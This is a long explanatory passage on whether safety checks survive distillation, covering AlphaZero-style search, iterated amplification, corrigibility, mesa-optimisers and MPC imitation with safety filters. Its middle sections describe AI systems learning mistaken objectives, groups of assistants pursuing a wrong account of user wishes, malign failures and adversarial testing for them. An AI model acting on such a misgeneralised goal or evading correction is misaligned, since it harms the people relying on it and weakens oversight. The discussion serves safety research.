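Here *Q(s,a)* is the action's average value so far, *P(s,a)* is its prior, *N* is the number of simulations run from the situation, *n* is the number of those simulations in which this action was chosen, and *c* sets the weight of exploration.

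Suppose the robot's planner has no hard check and avoids collisions only because they have low values. Values run from −1 to 1, *c* is 1.5, and each search has 800 simulations. Beside the van, the network that evaluates situations has not yet learned about hidden pedestrians, so the search rates carrying on at 0.6 and slowing at 0.1. If slowing starts with a prior of 20%, it gets about 16 visits, or 2% of the total. A student that copies these shares gives slowing a prior of 2% in the next round, where it gets one visit. Its prior then falls to about 0.1%, and the third search never tries slowing.

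With a prior of 0.001, the bonus for an unvisited action is at most 1.5 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.042. Unvisited actions start with a value of 0 in AlphaGo Zero, so while carrying on is worth 0.6, the search would need about 160,000 simulations to try slowing even once. Even if the evaluating network has learned that slowing is worth 0.9, the search can't use that estimate until it visits the action. With fewer simulations, it would try slowing only if the estimated values of the other actions fell, for example because a simulation of carrying on ended in a collision.

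*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough, which is the condition that fails here. The paper adds that these estimates are learned from relatively few independent examples, because each game provides a policy target for every move but only one result.

AlphaGo Zero counters the problem by adding random noise during self-play. It replaces each prior at the root with 75% of the prior plus 25% of a random share. With five actions, the average random share is 20%, so a prior of 0.001 rises to about 0.051 and the largest bonus to about 2.2, which is easily enough for the robot to try slowing. In Go, with up to 361 moves, the noise contributes less than 0.001 to the average move's prior. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023)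 found that noise and wider exploration improved decisions in tic-tac-toe, but did not test larger games.

The noise also applies only at the root, so deeper in the tree the search may still neglect a safe escape or, in a two-player game, the opponent's most dangerous reply. Self-play can correct this later if the game reaches that position, because the position then becomes the root of a new search.

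Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, two newer algorithms, change how the search picks candidate actions. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that the search adds a random number to each action's raw network score, keeps the top *k* actions, and then repeatedly discards the worse half as it estimates their values. With *k* set to five, the robot would examine all its actions at the root. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the method guarantees an improved policy if the value estimates are accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a guarantee as unusual for tree searches. But the guarantee concerns expected value, so it would not stop the search from choosing a dangerous action whose value the network overestimates.

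These algorithms also train the student on values instead of visit counts. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes how the value network fills in estimates for actions the search did not visit, so a lack of visits no longer pushes a safe action's prior towards zero. But filled-in values can undermine a safety check that blocks carrying on before the search visits that action. The value of carrying on may still look good, and the student will then learn to carry on unless the engineers also set that action's target to zero. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that filled-in values can give unvisited actions a large probability, which may be catastrophic where one bad move ends the episode. Its algorithm therefore chooses only among visited actions, a restriction that a student running without the search would not have.

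A hard check that runs in every round stays in the search, whatever the student has learned. It can also raise the prior of a safe action that the student has neglected. Suppose the student assigns 99% to carrying on, 0.1% each to slowing and stopping, and 0.4% each to steering left and right. If the check removes carrying on and rescales the rest, the prior for slowing rises from 0.1% to 10%, and its largest bonus from 0.042 to 4.2. But the student can still fail to learn the check, round after round, without anyone noticing while the search is running. The value network also learns from outcomes with the check switched on, so its estimates will be too optimistic for a student that acts alone.

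### Iterated amplification

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano proposes using a similar loop to train AI systems that are both very capable and aligned, meaning that they try to do what their operators want. He describes AlphaGo Zero's network as copying a search that keeps improving, and suggests replacing the tree search with a slower form of thinking that preserves alignment.

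One version starts with a person, *H*, and an assistant trained to imitate that person, *A*₀. The person then works with many copies of the assistant. To plan a client's week, for example, one copy schedules meetings and another balances the budget, while the person combines their answers. This group is slow and expensive but more capable than a single assistant, so engineers train a new assistant to imitate the whole group. In general,

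$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n))$$

The argument for safety works by induction. If the first assistant is aligned, and amplification and distillation always preserve alignment, then every later assistant is aligned too. Christiano thinks a tree search for a simple real-world goal would fail this condition, whereas letting an already well-meaning system think for longer might satisfy it. A commenter on his post calls making the distillation step safe the hardest challenge of the whole approach.

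Another commenter points out that the proposal lacks an advantage of Go, where every simulated game eventually has a winner, even if both sides play badly. These outcomes keep the network's estimates tied to reality. The robot's collisions could play a similar role in a simulator, but a group of assistants has no comparable signal of whether its advice was good.

Christiano and Amodei, writing for OpenAI, called their experiments with the method preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from real people. The experiments therefore did not test whether an assistant keeps a person's safety judgements over many rounds.

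### Safeguards against errors that multiply

Combining many assistants multiplies their opportunities to fail. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a system that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a task needs ten of its decisions and one failure ruins the result, the task fails 9.6% of the time. If engineers distil that group faithfully and combine ten copies of the new assistant, the failure rate reaches

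$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Christiano's first safeguard, reliability amplification, replaces each assistant with a committee of three copies that discuss the problem, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals are acceptable. If failures are independent and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the committee fails only when at least two copies do. A failure rate of 1% then falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of at least one failure in a series of ten committees is about 0.3%. Christiano notes that when a question has many acceptable answers, good copies may not recognise each other's proposals as acceptable. If they can't, the vote is no better than picking a proposal at random, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

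When distillation loses a check, copies of the student are unlikely to fail independently. If the robot's student never learned to slow beside hedges, all three copies will probably make the same mistake. Even if their failures were independent, a vote among three copies that each fail 90% of the time would fail about 97% of the time.

Security amplification addresses situations that reliably cause failure, which Christiano calls attacks. In *universality and security amplification*, he proposes splitting a question into pieces so small that no assistant ever sees an attack. He measures the complexity of a question *Q* as

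$$k(Q)=-\log\mu(Q)$$

where *μ(Q)* is the probability that a specified random procedure produces the question. The method can work only if the simplest attack is more complex than the smallest questions the system needs. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful person, and fairly unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰.

Splitting a task among assistants can destroy a safety check before distillation begins. Christiano's example, which he credits to Wei Dai, is a translator who understands sentences without being able to explain how. If no assistant is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Similarly, in a street scene, one assistant might see a ball roll into the road while another sees a parked van. A person looking at the whole scene would expect a child to follow the ball. If neither assistant makes the connection,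 the group does not check for the child.

Christiano also acknowledges that a group of well-behaved assistants may misbehave as a whole. One might work out what the user wants and another how best to achieve it, and together they could pursue a mistaken account of the user's wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the research institute MIRI, objected more broadly that he could see no concrete setup in which all parts of the scheme would work at once.

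The third safeguard is training for worst-case behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on Christiano's idea, separates the requirement that a model do well on average from the requirement that it behave acceptably on every input. For the second, Christiano suggests training an adversary to find failures, inspecting the network's internal computations, or proving that no bad input exists. A proof requires a precise definition of bad behaviour, and he suggests using a slow, trusted model as the standard for a fast one. For the robot, this would mean verifying the student against its planner.

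Christiano's optimism depends on a distinction between malign and benign failures, which matters for safety checks lost in distillation. He is mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful. Such behaviour needs abilities the network also used in training, so inspectors have something to find. He thinks inspection is much less likely to catch a failure that is benign in this sense, such as a robot hitting a pedestrian because it never learned about hedges.

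*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the adversarial method on a classifier that filters descriptions of injuries out of generated stories. People searched for mistakes, some with a software tool, and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found. Finding a new mistake then took about twice as long, but people still found them. The classifier also stays in place at run time, which is an easier case than a policy that has to be safe by itself.

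### Whether a system can learn to accept correction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano relies on a disposition to accept correction, keep people informed and leave them in control, because he does not expect every round to copy human values perfectly. A corrigible system that slightly misunderstands its operators would still want its successor to understand them better. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. He also argues that it is much easier to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button than to learn everything they value.

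Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively about Christiano's proposals, doubted that a system could learn corrigibility safely. A corrigible person has to build a picture of the user, interpret ambiguous requests and balance competing wishes, and mostly cannot explain how they do it. Training on small pieces of a task leaves out this knowledge and produces an assistant that takes requests too literally. Training on large pieces keeps more of it but exposes the person to manipulation, which the assistant would then learn to imitate. The system could later study human behaviour from outside sources, but it would face the same trade-off.

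Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. Part of the disagreement was about definitions. He counts an assistant as corrigible if it does its best to help its user stay in control, even if clumsily, and he expects its competence to grow with amplification. Dai had understood the term to require, from the start, near-human skill at modelling the user, and later added a note to his post about the difference.

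Even under Christiano's definition of corrigibility, the system must recognise when it needs correction. Another participant in the discussion argued that it must identify high-impact actions to ask permission before taking them, and that it would learn to do this from examples that may not resemble later cases. Christiano conceded in *Corrigibility* that learned corrigibility can't protect against failures of robustness. Commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely or found a training method believed to ensure it.

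### Direct and amortised optimisers

Beren Millidge, who wrote the 2022 Conjecture essay on direct and amortised optimisers, gives a reason to think distillation could make a system safer. With enough computing power, a search can find plans unlike any it has found before. An amortised policy has learned a distribution of solutions, so he expects its behaviour in new situations to stay close to that distribution. If the training data contain almost no unsafe behaviour, more computation should mainly make the policy imitate the data more closely, and the main risk would be poor generalisation.

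For example, suppose the robot's collision model leaves out dog leads. A planner that runs more simulations might find that the quickest route passes between a dog and its owner. A student trained on ordinary deliveries would be unlikely to take that route, but it may also fail to slow at a hedge where the planner's check would have worked. Distillation could therefore make the robot less likely to exploit gaps in the collision model, but more likely to miss hazards in unfamiliar situations that the planner's check would catch.

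Several readers of the essay questioned how predictable an amortised policy would be. Millidge expects generalisation to improve predictably as networks grow, but one reader replied that error rates on familiar data may be a poor guide to those on unfamiliar data, which no one can list in advance. Another observed that a policy will learn unwanted solutions if they get into its training data, and that removing them could be as hard as restricting the search. In expert iteration, the search generates new training data every round, so if it finds the route through the dog lead, the next student will learn that route too.

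The sharpest disagreement is over whether a network can search internally. Millidge thought this was possible but difficult, because the network has a fixed number of layers and no loops. Critics answered that no one knows what structure a search needs, and that a network trained to imitate a search might generalise like one. Researchers later found look-ahead inside Leela's chess network, which partly supports the critics but does not show a general search that could find plans unlike those in training.

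### Learned optimisers

If a student does search internally, it matters what it is searching for. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches for good network weights. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. They warn that safety properties of the training objective may not transfer to the objective the network learned.

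In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and both objectives earn full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The paper calls such a system pseudo-aligned.

The robot's student could have a similar fault. Progress towards the delivery address is rewarded in almost every training record, but few records depend on avoiding a hidden pedestrian. An internal search might therefore learn to plan routes well but learn only a crude version of the check, such as keeping away from vans. A stronger student would then get better at finding fast routes past hedges, without checking for pedestrians behind them. This danger differs from the one Millidge describes, because the network's skill carries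 over to new streets without its caution.

Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a theoretical risk in 2019. They wrote that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that the conditions for producing them were poorly understood. An internal search could also help preserve a safety check if the network learned to simulate pedestrians as well as routes.

### Predictions and tests

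| Argument | What it predicts about checks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The prior and the search reinforce each other | Without noise, wide sampling or a hard check, the search can stop examining a safe action | Follows from the selection formula; noise and wider exploration helped in tic-tac-toe |
| Iterated amplification | Checks last if every step preserves them; otherwise failures multiply | Early experiments did not test safety judgements over many rounds |
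| Corrigibility corrects small errors | Later rounds repair small losses | An informal argument, with no agreed definition or training method in 2018 |
| Amortised policies stay close to their data | The student loses a check by generalising badly and rarely finds new ways around it | Chess and Go networks do fail in unusual positions; the second half remains a conjecture |
| Safety may not transfer to learned optimisers | The student pursues its goal skilfully without the check | Chess networks look ahead, but this does not show that they have a conflicting objective |

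Repeated rounds don't always reduce safety. STAIR's language model became safer with each round, though its average scores could hide a decline on a rare kind of request.

The robot's manufacturer could test the first prediction in a simulator with known hazards. It would run the training loop for ten rounds, once with a hard check and once without. After each round, it would measure the student's violation rate with the search turned off. Recording the prior for the safe action in each hazard would show whether the search was about to stop examining that action.

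Distinguishing Millidge's prediction from that of Hubinger and colleagues would require a different test, using street layouts unlike any in training and a shortcut that violates the safety check. If the student drove hesitantly or repeated familiar manoeuvres, that would fit Millidge's account. If it consistently found and took the shortcut, wherever the engineers put it, that would be evidence that it had learned to search for ways to reach the goal without applying the safety check.

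## Methods for keeping the check

Most methods for keeping a check in a distilled controller come from control engineering, where the teacher is usually model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller measures the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and solves a short planning problem. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, write the total cost to be minimised as

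$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}S(x_k,u_k)+V(x_N)$$

Here *x*ₖ is the state that a model predicts after *k* steps, *u*ₖ is the action taken there, *S* is the cost of one step and *V* is the cost of the final state. The planner checks safety by requiring every predicted state and action to stay within stated limits. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and solves the problem again from there.

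Many versions also require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a simple known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the delivery robot, an example is a standstill.

A planner often can't solve its optimization problem fast enough to control a machine in real time. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) used MPC to swing up and balance a pendulum on a rotating arm. The planner averaged 114 milliseconds per decision and sometimes took 733. A network trained to copy it averaged 0.4 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

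### Training for fewer violations

The simplest addition to the training loss is a penalty term. The student still loses points for departing from the teacher's action, but it also loses points for any action outside the safe range, in proportion to the squared distance from the nearest safe action. Suppose a teacher's recorded speed is 1 metre per second in a place where only 0.6 is safe. With a penalty weight of λ, the loss for a speed *v* above 0.6 is

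$$\tfrac12(v-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(v-0.6)^2$$

and the speed that minimises it is

$$v=0.6+\frac{0.4}{1+\lambda}$$

A weight of 1 gives 0.8, a weight of 10 gives about 0.64 and a weight of 100 gives about 0.604. No finite weight gives 0.6, because the penalty's effect falls to zero at the edge of the safe range, while the teacher's example still pushes the speed higher. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The robot's planner gives only safe examples, so this conflict wouldn't arise in any single situation. But one network handles every situation, and training it on ordinary decisions can still worsen its decisions in hazardous situations.

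A logarithmic barrier uses −log *d* instead, where *d* is the distance to the limit, so the loss grows without bound as the student approaches the limit from inside. De Baecke and colleagues found that training with the barrier alone was unstable because it did not guide a student already outside the limit back inside, so they added a squared penalty outside the limit.

Both terms need a formula for the safe range. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) instead trains a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an action leads to a safe state, and adds −λ log *p* to the loss. The classifier uses the car's full state during training, but the student can learn to drive from camera images. In simulated racing, this method satisfied constraints better than plain imitation.

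Engineers can also weight dangerous moments more heavily in the ordinary loss. PlanKD, a 2024 method for compressing driving networks, gave more weight to the points on a planned path that mattered most for safety. For the robot's one-in-10,000 hazard, a weight of 1,000 would raise the added average loss from 0.000005 to about 0.005 nats, enough to outweigh small improvements in ordinary decisions. But someone has to identify the hazards first, and the manufacturer would still have only about a hundred examples of them. Cao, Joa and Borrelli add that such weighting works less well if the teacher takes risks.

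Weighting training examples can also help when a teacher gives different answers in nearly identical situations. If a planner steers left around a bollard in half the records and right in the other half, a student trained with a squared-error loss learns the average and drives straight at the bollard. De Baecke and colleagues compare each recorded plan with its neighbours and give more weight to plans that reach the goal sooner, which reduces the problem but doesn't resolve the conflict when both routes are equally fast.

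### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli train for imitation and safety in separate steps instead of adding the two aims together. Their training takes one step towards the teacher's actions, then several safety steps that move the student's own actions towards the nearest safe ones. It recalculates the nearest safe actions before each safety step. If each safety step halved the distance to the safe range, less than 1% of that distance would remain after seven steps.

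The researchers tested this on a simulated racing car. An episode counted as a violation if the car strayed too far from the centre of the track or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. The teacher was an MPC controller that drove fast but often broke these limits, so the researchers also built a safety filter for it. None of the student policies used a filter when driving.

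| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Teacher with the filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Student of the unfiltered teacher | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Student of the filtered teacher | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Student trained with the best penalty weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Student trained with interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Training a student on the filtered teacher directly tests whether a check survives distillation. The teacher had no violations in 120 episodes, but the student had 24 in 360. Training on safe examples more than halved the violation rate compared with training on unfiltered ones, though it didn't reproduce the filter.

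Interleaved steps reduced violations to about a sixth of the best penalty's rate without slowing the car. The weight given to safety affected the two methods differently. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 slowed the car and increased violations from 5.8% to 20.7%. With interleaved steps, violations occurred in 12.7% of episodes at weights of 1 or less and in 1.2% at weights of 10 and 100.

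Cao and Borrelli's mathematical analysis does not explain this success, because it assumes that each safety step moves the student's actions fairly directly towards the safe range. In the racing task, the filter intervened in only 6–7.5% of the states used for safety steps. All states share the same network weights, so 88–95% of the squared change in the student's output occurred in states that needed no correction.

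The improvement came through the training data. The students collected their data with DAgger, so a student that drove more safely early in training reached different states and received the teacher's answers for those states. Cao and Borrelli trained new students by plain imitation on the final data from a run with interleaved steps. These students violated a limit in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for students trained on data from an ordinary run. The researchers didn't repeat this with data from the penalty method, so it is unclear how much better the interleaved data were than the penalty data.

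The method's mathematical conditions are easier to meet when unsafe actions are common. In a simpler control problem, the unconstrained plan broke the limits at about 70% of the training states, and interleaving cut violating episodes from 58% to 0–1%. When the network had to output a single action and needed correction at only 1.5% of states, progress towards the best safe policy stalled. Hazards are much rarer than that in the robot's records, so the manufacturer would probably need to build a separate set of hazardous situations for the safety steps.

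### From training error to a guarantee

A guarantee requires a limit on how far the student's action can differ from the teacher's, including in situations missing from the data. Alsmeier and colleagues derive this limit from Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving its input by a distance *d* never changes its output by more than *Ld*.

Suppose a new situation is a distance *d* from the nearest training point. Between the two, the teacher's action changes by at most *L*₁*d* and the student's by at most *L*₂*d*. If their actions differ by at most *e* at the training point, then in the new situation they differ by at most

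$$e+(L_1+L_2)d$$

With a combined constant of 10, a training error of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, every possible situation must lie within (0.1 − 0.05)/10 = 0.005 of a training point. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and distance means the largest difference in any one input, a grid needs 100 points per input, or 10,000 points for two inputs and 10¹² for six. With the straight-line distance that Alsmeier and colleagues use, a grid needs about 20,000 points for two inputs and 2 × 10¹⁴ for six.

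The derivation also assumes that the teacher's action never changes abruptly. A planner that switches from full speed to hard braking when a person comes within reach has no finite Lipschitz constant. De Baecke and colleagues point out that planners designed to reach a goal as fast as possible tend to switch between extremes, so their student networks need especially dense data near the switching points.

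Even in a small problem, the bound can be far from the actual error. Alsmeier and colleagues trained two networks to balance a pendulum, using 350 grid points and two inputs. One network also learned to match the slope of the teacher's response at each point, which reduced its Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208. Even if 350 points covered the permitted states as evenly as possible, the bound for this network would be above 30 units of torque, while the largest difference from the teacher in their test run was 0.65. Alsmeier and colleagues were testing the training method and claimed no guarantee, and the networks broke the limits in 47% and 40% of the steps.

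A bound on the student's error is useful only if the teacher plans with a margin for that error. Suppose the robot's speed can differ from the planner's by 0.1 metres per second. Over ten steps of 0.2 seconds, the robot could end up 20 centimetres from its predicted position. If the planner keeps an extra 20 centimetres from people, the student's error won't bring the robot closer to them than safety allows. Engineers call this constraint tightening, and the margin usually has to grow along the plan because errors accumulate.

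Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, applied this to a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. Their planner planned 180 steps ahead and could tolerate an error of 0.0051 in the coolant flow, which ranged from 0 to 2. Their formula shrinks the permitted range of states by about 0.2% after one step and 27% by the end. An earlier method of calculating the margins would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve in practice.

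Hertneck and colleagues checked the error by sampling instead of using a Lipschitz bound. They started the student from 34,980 random states and compared its action with the teacher's at every state along the way. It stayed within the tolerance throughout 99.87% of the runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives the most by which this share could plausibly exceed the true one. With *n* runs and a 1% chance of being wrong,

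$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2n}}\approx 0.0087$$

The true share is therefore at least 0.9987 − 0.0087, or 99%, with 99% confidence. A run within the tolerance satisfies the constraints, so the student is safe from at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer and used 1.6 million training examples. The network takes 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 710 milliseconds for the planner.

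The guarantee applies only to starting states drawn the same way as those in the test, and it may exclude up to 1% of them. If a robot's hazards appear in one in 10,000 starting states, a student could fail in every one of those states and still pass the test. A stricter test would have to sample hazards separately.

### Verifying the student's whole plan

In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained students to output the teacher's entire sequence of actions, so that a verifier could examine more than a single action. At run time, a program simulates the sequence once and checks that every predicted state satisfies the constraints and that the last state lies in the terminal set.

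The program also stores a safe plan from the previous step. If the student's new plan fails the test, or does worse on the control objective than the stored plan, the machine follows the stored plan. After each action, the program removes that action from the chosen plan and appends one from the terminal controller. The result becomes the new stored plan.

Suppose the robot's stored plan is to slow beside the van and stop. The student proposes continuing at full speed, and the simulation predicts a possible collision. The program rejects the proposal, so the robot takes the next step of its stored plan instead. Even if the student's next ten proposals also fail, the robot can finish slowing down and remain stopped.

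The proof works by induction. The first stored plan is safe by assumption. If the model is exact, carrying out the first action leads to the predicted state, from which the rest of the plan is still safe. The added action keeps the system inside the terminal set, so the new stored plan is safe too. None of these steps depends on the student's accuracy.

| Simulated system | Safe runs, student alone | Safe runs with the check | Steps that used the stored plan |
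|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 99.9% | 100% | 48.8% |
| Quadcopter near a wall | 84.8% | 100% | 8.2% |

Frequent use of the stored plan doesn't always mean the student is dangerous. With the reactor, the program almost always rejected the student's plan because it scored worse on the control objective. With the quadcopter, most rejections involved a predicted violation, such as hitting the wall.

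For the quadcopter, the network took 0.065 milliseconds and the simulation another 0.146, while the full planning problem took more than a second to solve. The network made planning fast, and a single simulation was enough to catch its errors. Such a check is faster than searching for a better plan because it examines only one plan.

Hose and colleagues assume an exact model, an accurately measured state and a safe plan at the start. They leave differences between the model and the real system to future work. An exact model is especially hard to assume for the robot, because the model would have to include hidden pedestrians and every movement they might make.

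Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, keep this check but train the network without copying a planner's actions. They simulate the network's plans with a known model and penalise high costs and violations. They also reward a new plan for having a lower cost than the remainder of the previous one, which makes the run-time program more likely to accept it. In four simulated systems, the program applied 97.2–99.1% of the network's plans, and its average cost was within 0.3% of the planner's in episodes that both completed.

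Clement and colleagues also relaxed the cost test, because near the goal it rejected plans over tiny differences. A new plan's cost may now exceed the stored plan's, but by less than the cost of the preceding step. The safety test stays the same, and the system still converges on its goal, though the proof requires a suitable terminal set. They checked this requirement numerically on many sample states for the quadcopter and a chain of connected masses, which is weaker than proving it for every state.

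### Filters that correct one action

A safety filter can correct a student's action without the student's whole plan. De Baecke and colleagues put one in the last layer of their network. It selects the action closest to the network's output that keeps the next state in a control-invariant set. Every state in such a set has at least one permitted action that keeps the system in the set, so the system can remain safe indefinitely.

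If engineers calculate this set beforehand, the filter only has to check one step ahead. For the robot, the set would exclude any speed at which it couldn't stop before reaching a place where someone might appear. The set becomes difficult to calculate as the number of state variables grows. Control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach danger, are a more conservative substitute.

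Because the filter is part of the network, training compares the teacher's action with the filtered output. De Baecke and colleagues ran the controller on a real pendulum at 250 decisions a second, and its movements closely matched the simulation. They did not report a violation rate or measure the filter's delay separately. Their controller corrects for differences between the model and the machine, but sensor noise and remaining differences still caused small, rapid adjustments near the upright position.

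A predictive safety filter, like the one that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested with a drone, doesn't need a precomputed answer for every next state. It solves a planning problem of its own, which Cao, Joa and Borrelli write as

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-\hat u\rVert^2$$

Here *û* is the student's proposed action. The planned actions must keep every predicted state within the limits and bring the system to a region known to be safe. The filter applies *u*₀, the first action of the plan, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

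This filter needs the full state of the system, so it can't work directly from a camera image. If the image doesn't show whether anyone is behind the van, the filter has to allow for a person there. The filter also brings back some of the delay that distillation removed. Hose and colleagues warn that solving such a problem can take a lot of computation and that the worst-case time has no reliable limit. A robot that must act every 0.2 seconds would need a fallback for any calculation that takes longer.

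Cao and Borrelli used a simpler filter for their racing car. It tries 57 actions around the proposed one and follows each with a backup manoeuvre that brakes and steers towards the centre of the track. An action passes if the car stays on the track for 15 predicted steps with a 2-centimetre margin. The filter removed all the teacher's violations and slowed its laps by only about 1%. They recommend keeping a run-time filter as a fallback even for a policy trained with interleaved steps.

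### Using search to find the student's faults

The manufacturer can also use the planner to test the student before release, when delay matters less. The test has to establish that a safe action was available before a collision counts as the student's mistake, because a pedestrian may have stepped out too late for any robot to stop.

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.75 metres to stop and covers 0.3 metres between decisions. A simulated pedestrian stands in its path, with no room to steer around them. At a distance of 0.9 metres, the planner finds a plan that stops the robot in time, so that state is safe. The student keeps going instead, and at 0.6 metres even immediate braking ends in a collision, so the student's mistake was its action at 0.9 metres.

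Software can find such actions by working backwards through a failed run and searching for a safe plan at each state. The student's action at the last state with a safe plan is the one that made the collision unavoidable. If the pedestrian can move, the plan must work for every movement the model allows. It must also depend only on what the robot could have observed, or the test will count the student's action as an error even when the robot couldn't have seen the pedestrian. The safe plan from that last state then becomes a new training example.

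A search can prove a state safe in the model by finding one safe plan, but to prove it unsafe, the search has to rule out every sequence of actions. De Baecke and colleagues ran their planner and student from the same 1,000 starting states and counted how often each balanced the pendulum in time. Both succeeded in 91.5% of cases. Only the planner succeeded in 4.3%, so the student failed in cases where success was possible. Only the student succeeded in another 4.2%, which shows that a planner's failure doesn't prove the task impossible from that state.

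Cao, Joa and Borrelli faced the same problem when labelling examples for their safety classifier. Every state in a successful run is safe, because the rest of the run shows how to reach the goal. A failed run may contain many safe states before its first serious mistake, so they don't label a state from a failed run as unsafe if safe states surround it.

Running the planner at every state is slow, so De Baecke and colleagues use the student network to decide where to run it. Besides an action, the network predicts the time left until the pendulum reaches its goal. If the controller is working well, this estimate should fall by one time step at every step. When the estimate stalls or jumps, the software runs the planner to get the correct actions from around that point. This method matched ordinary DAgger's failure rate with less than half the data and about a third of the training time.

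Like a gate based on the student's confidence, the shortcut could miss faults that the student can't recognise. If the robot has not learned about hidden pedestrians, its estimated delivery time may keep falling as it speeds past the van. Some of the planner's tests should therefore cover both randomly chosen states and hazards that engineers have added deliberately.

| Method | Promise | Main assumptions | Added cost at run time | Measured result |
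|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty term | Fewer violations | The penalty covers the real hazards | None | Violating episodes fell from 15.3% to 5.8% (Cao and Borrelli) |
| Interleaved safety steps | Fewer violations | Training can calculate nearby safe actions | None | Violating episodes fell from 15.3% to 1.0% (Cao and Borrelli) |
| Tightened constraints with a tested error limit | Safe from at least 99% of starts, with 99% confidence | Accurate model; starts resemble those tested | None | 99.87% of runs stayed within the error limit (Hertneck and colleagues) |
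| Check on the student's whole plan | No violations | Exact model and state; a safe first plan | 0.146 ms for the quadcopter | Safe runs rose from 84.8% to 100% (Hose and colleagues) |
| Filter in the last layer | No violations | Accurate model and state; a known control-invariant set | One correction per decision | Worked on a real pendulum; no violation rate (De Baecke and colleagues) |
| Predictive safety filter | No violations | Accurate model; full state; a known safe end region | A small planning problem per decision | The teacher's violating episodes fell from 25.8% to 0% (Cao and Borrelli) |
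| Search for the student's faults | Finds mistakes to correct | A realistic simulator; a planner that can find safe plans | None | Only the planner succeeded from 4.3% of starts (De Baecke and colleagues) |
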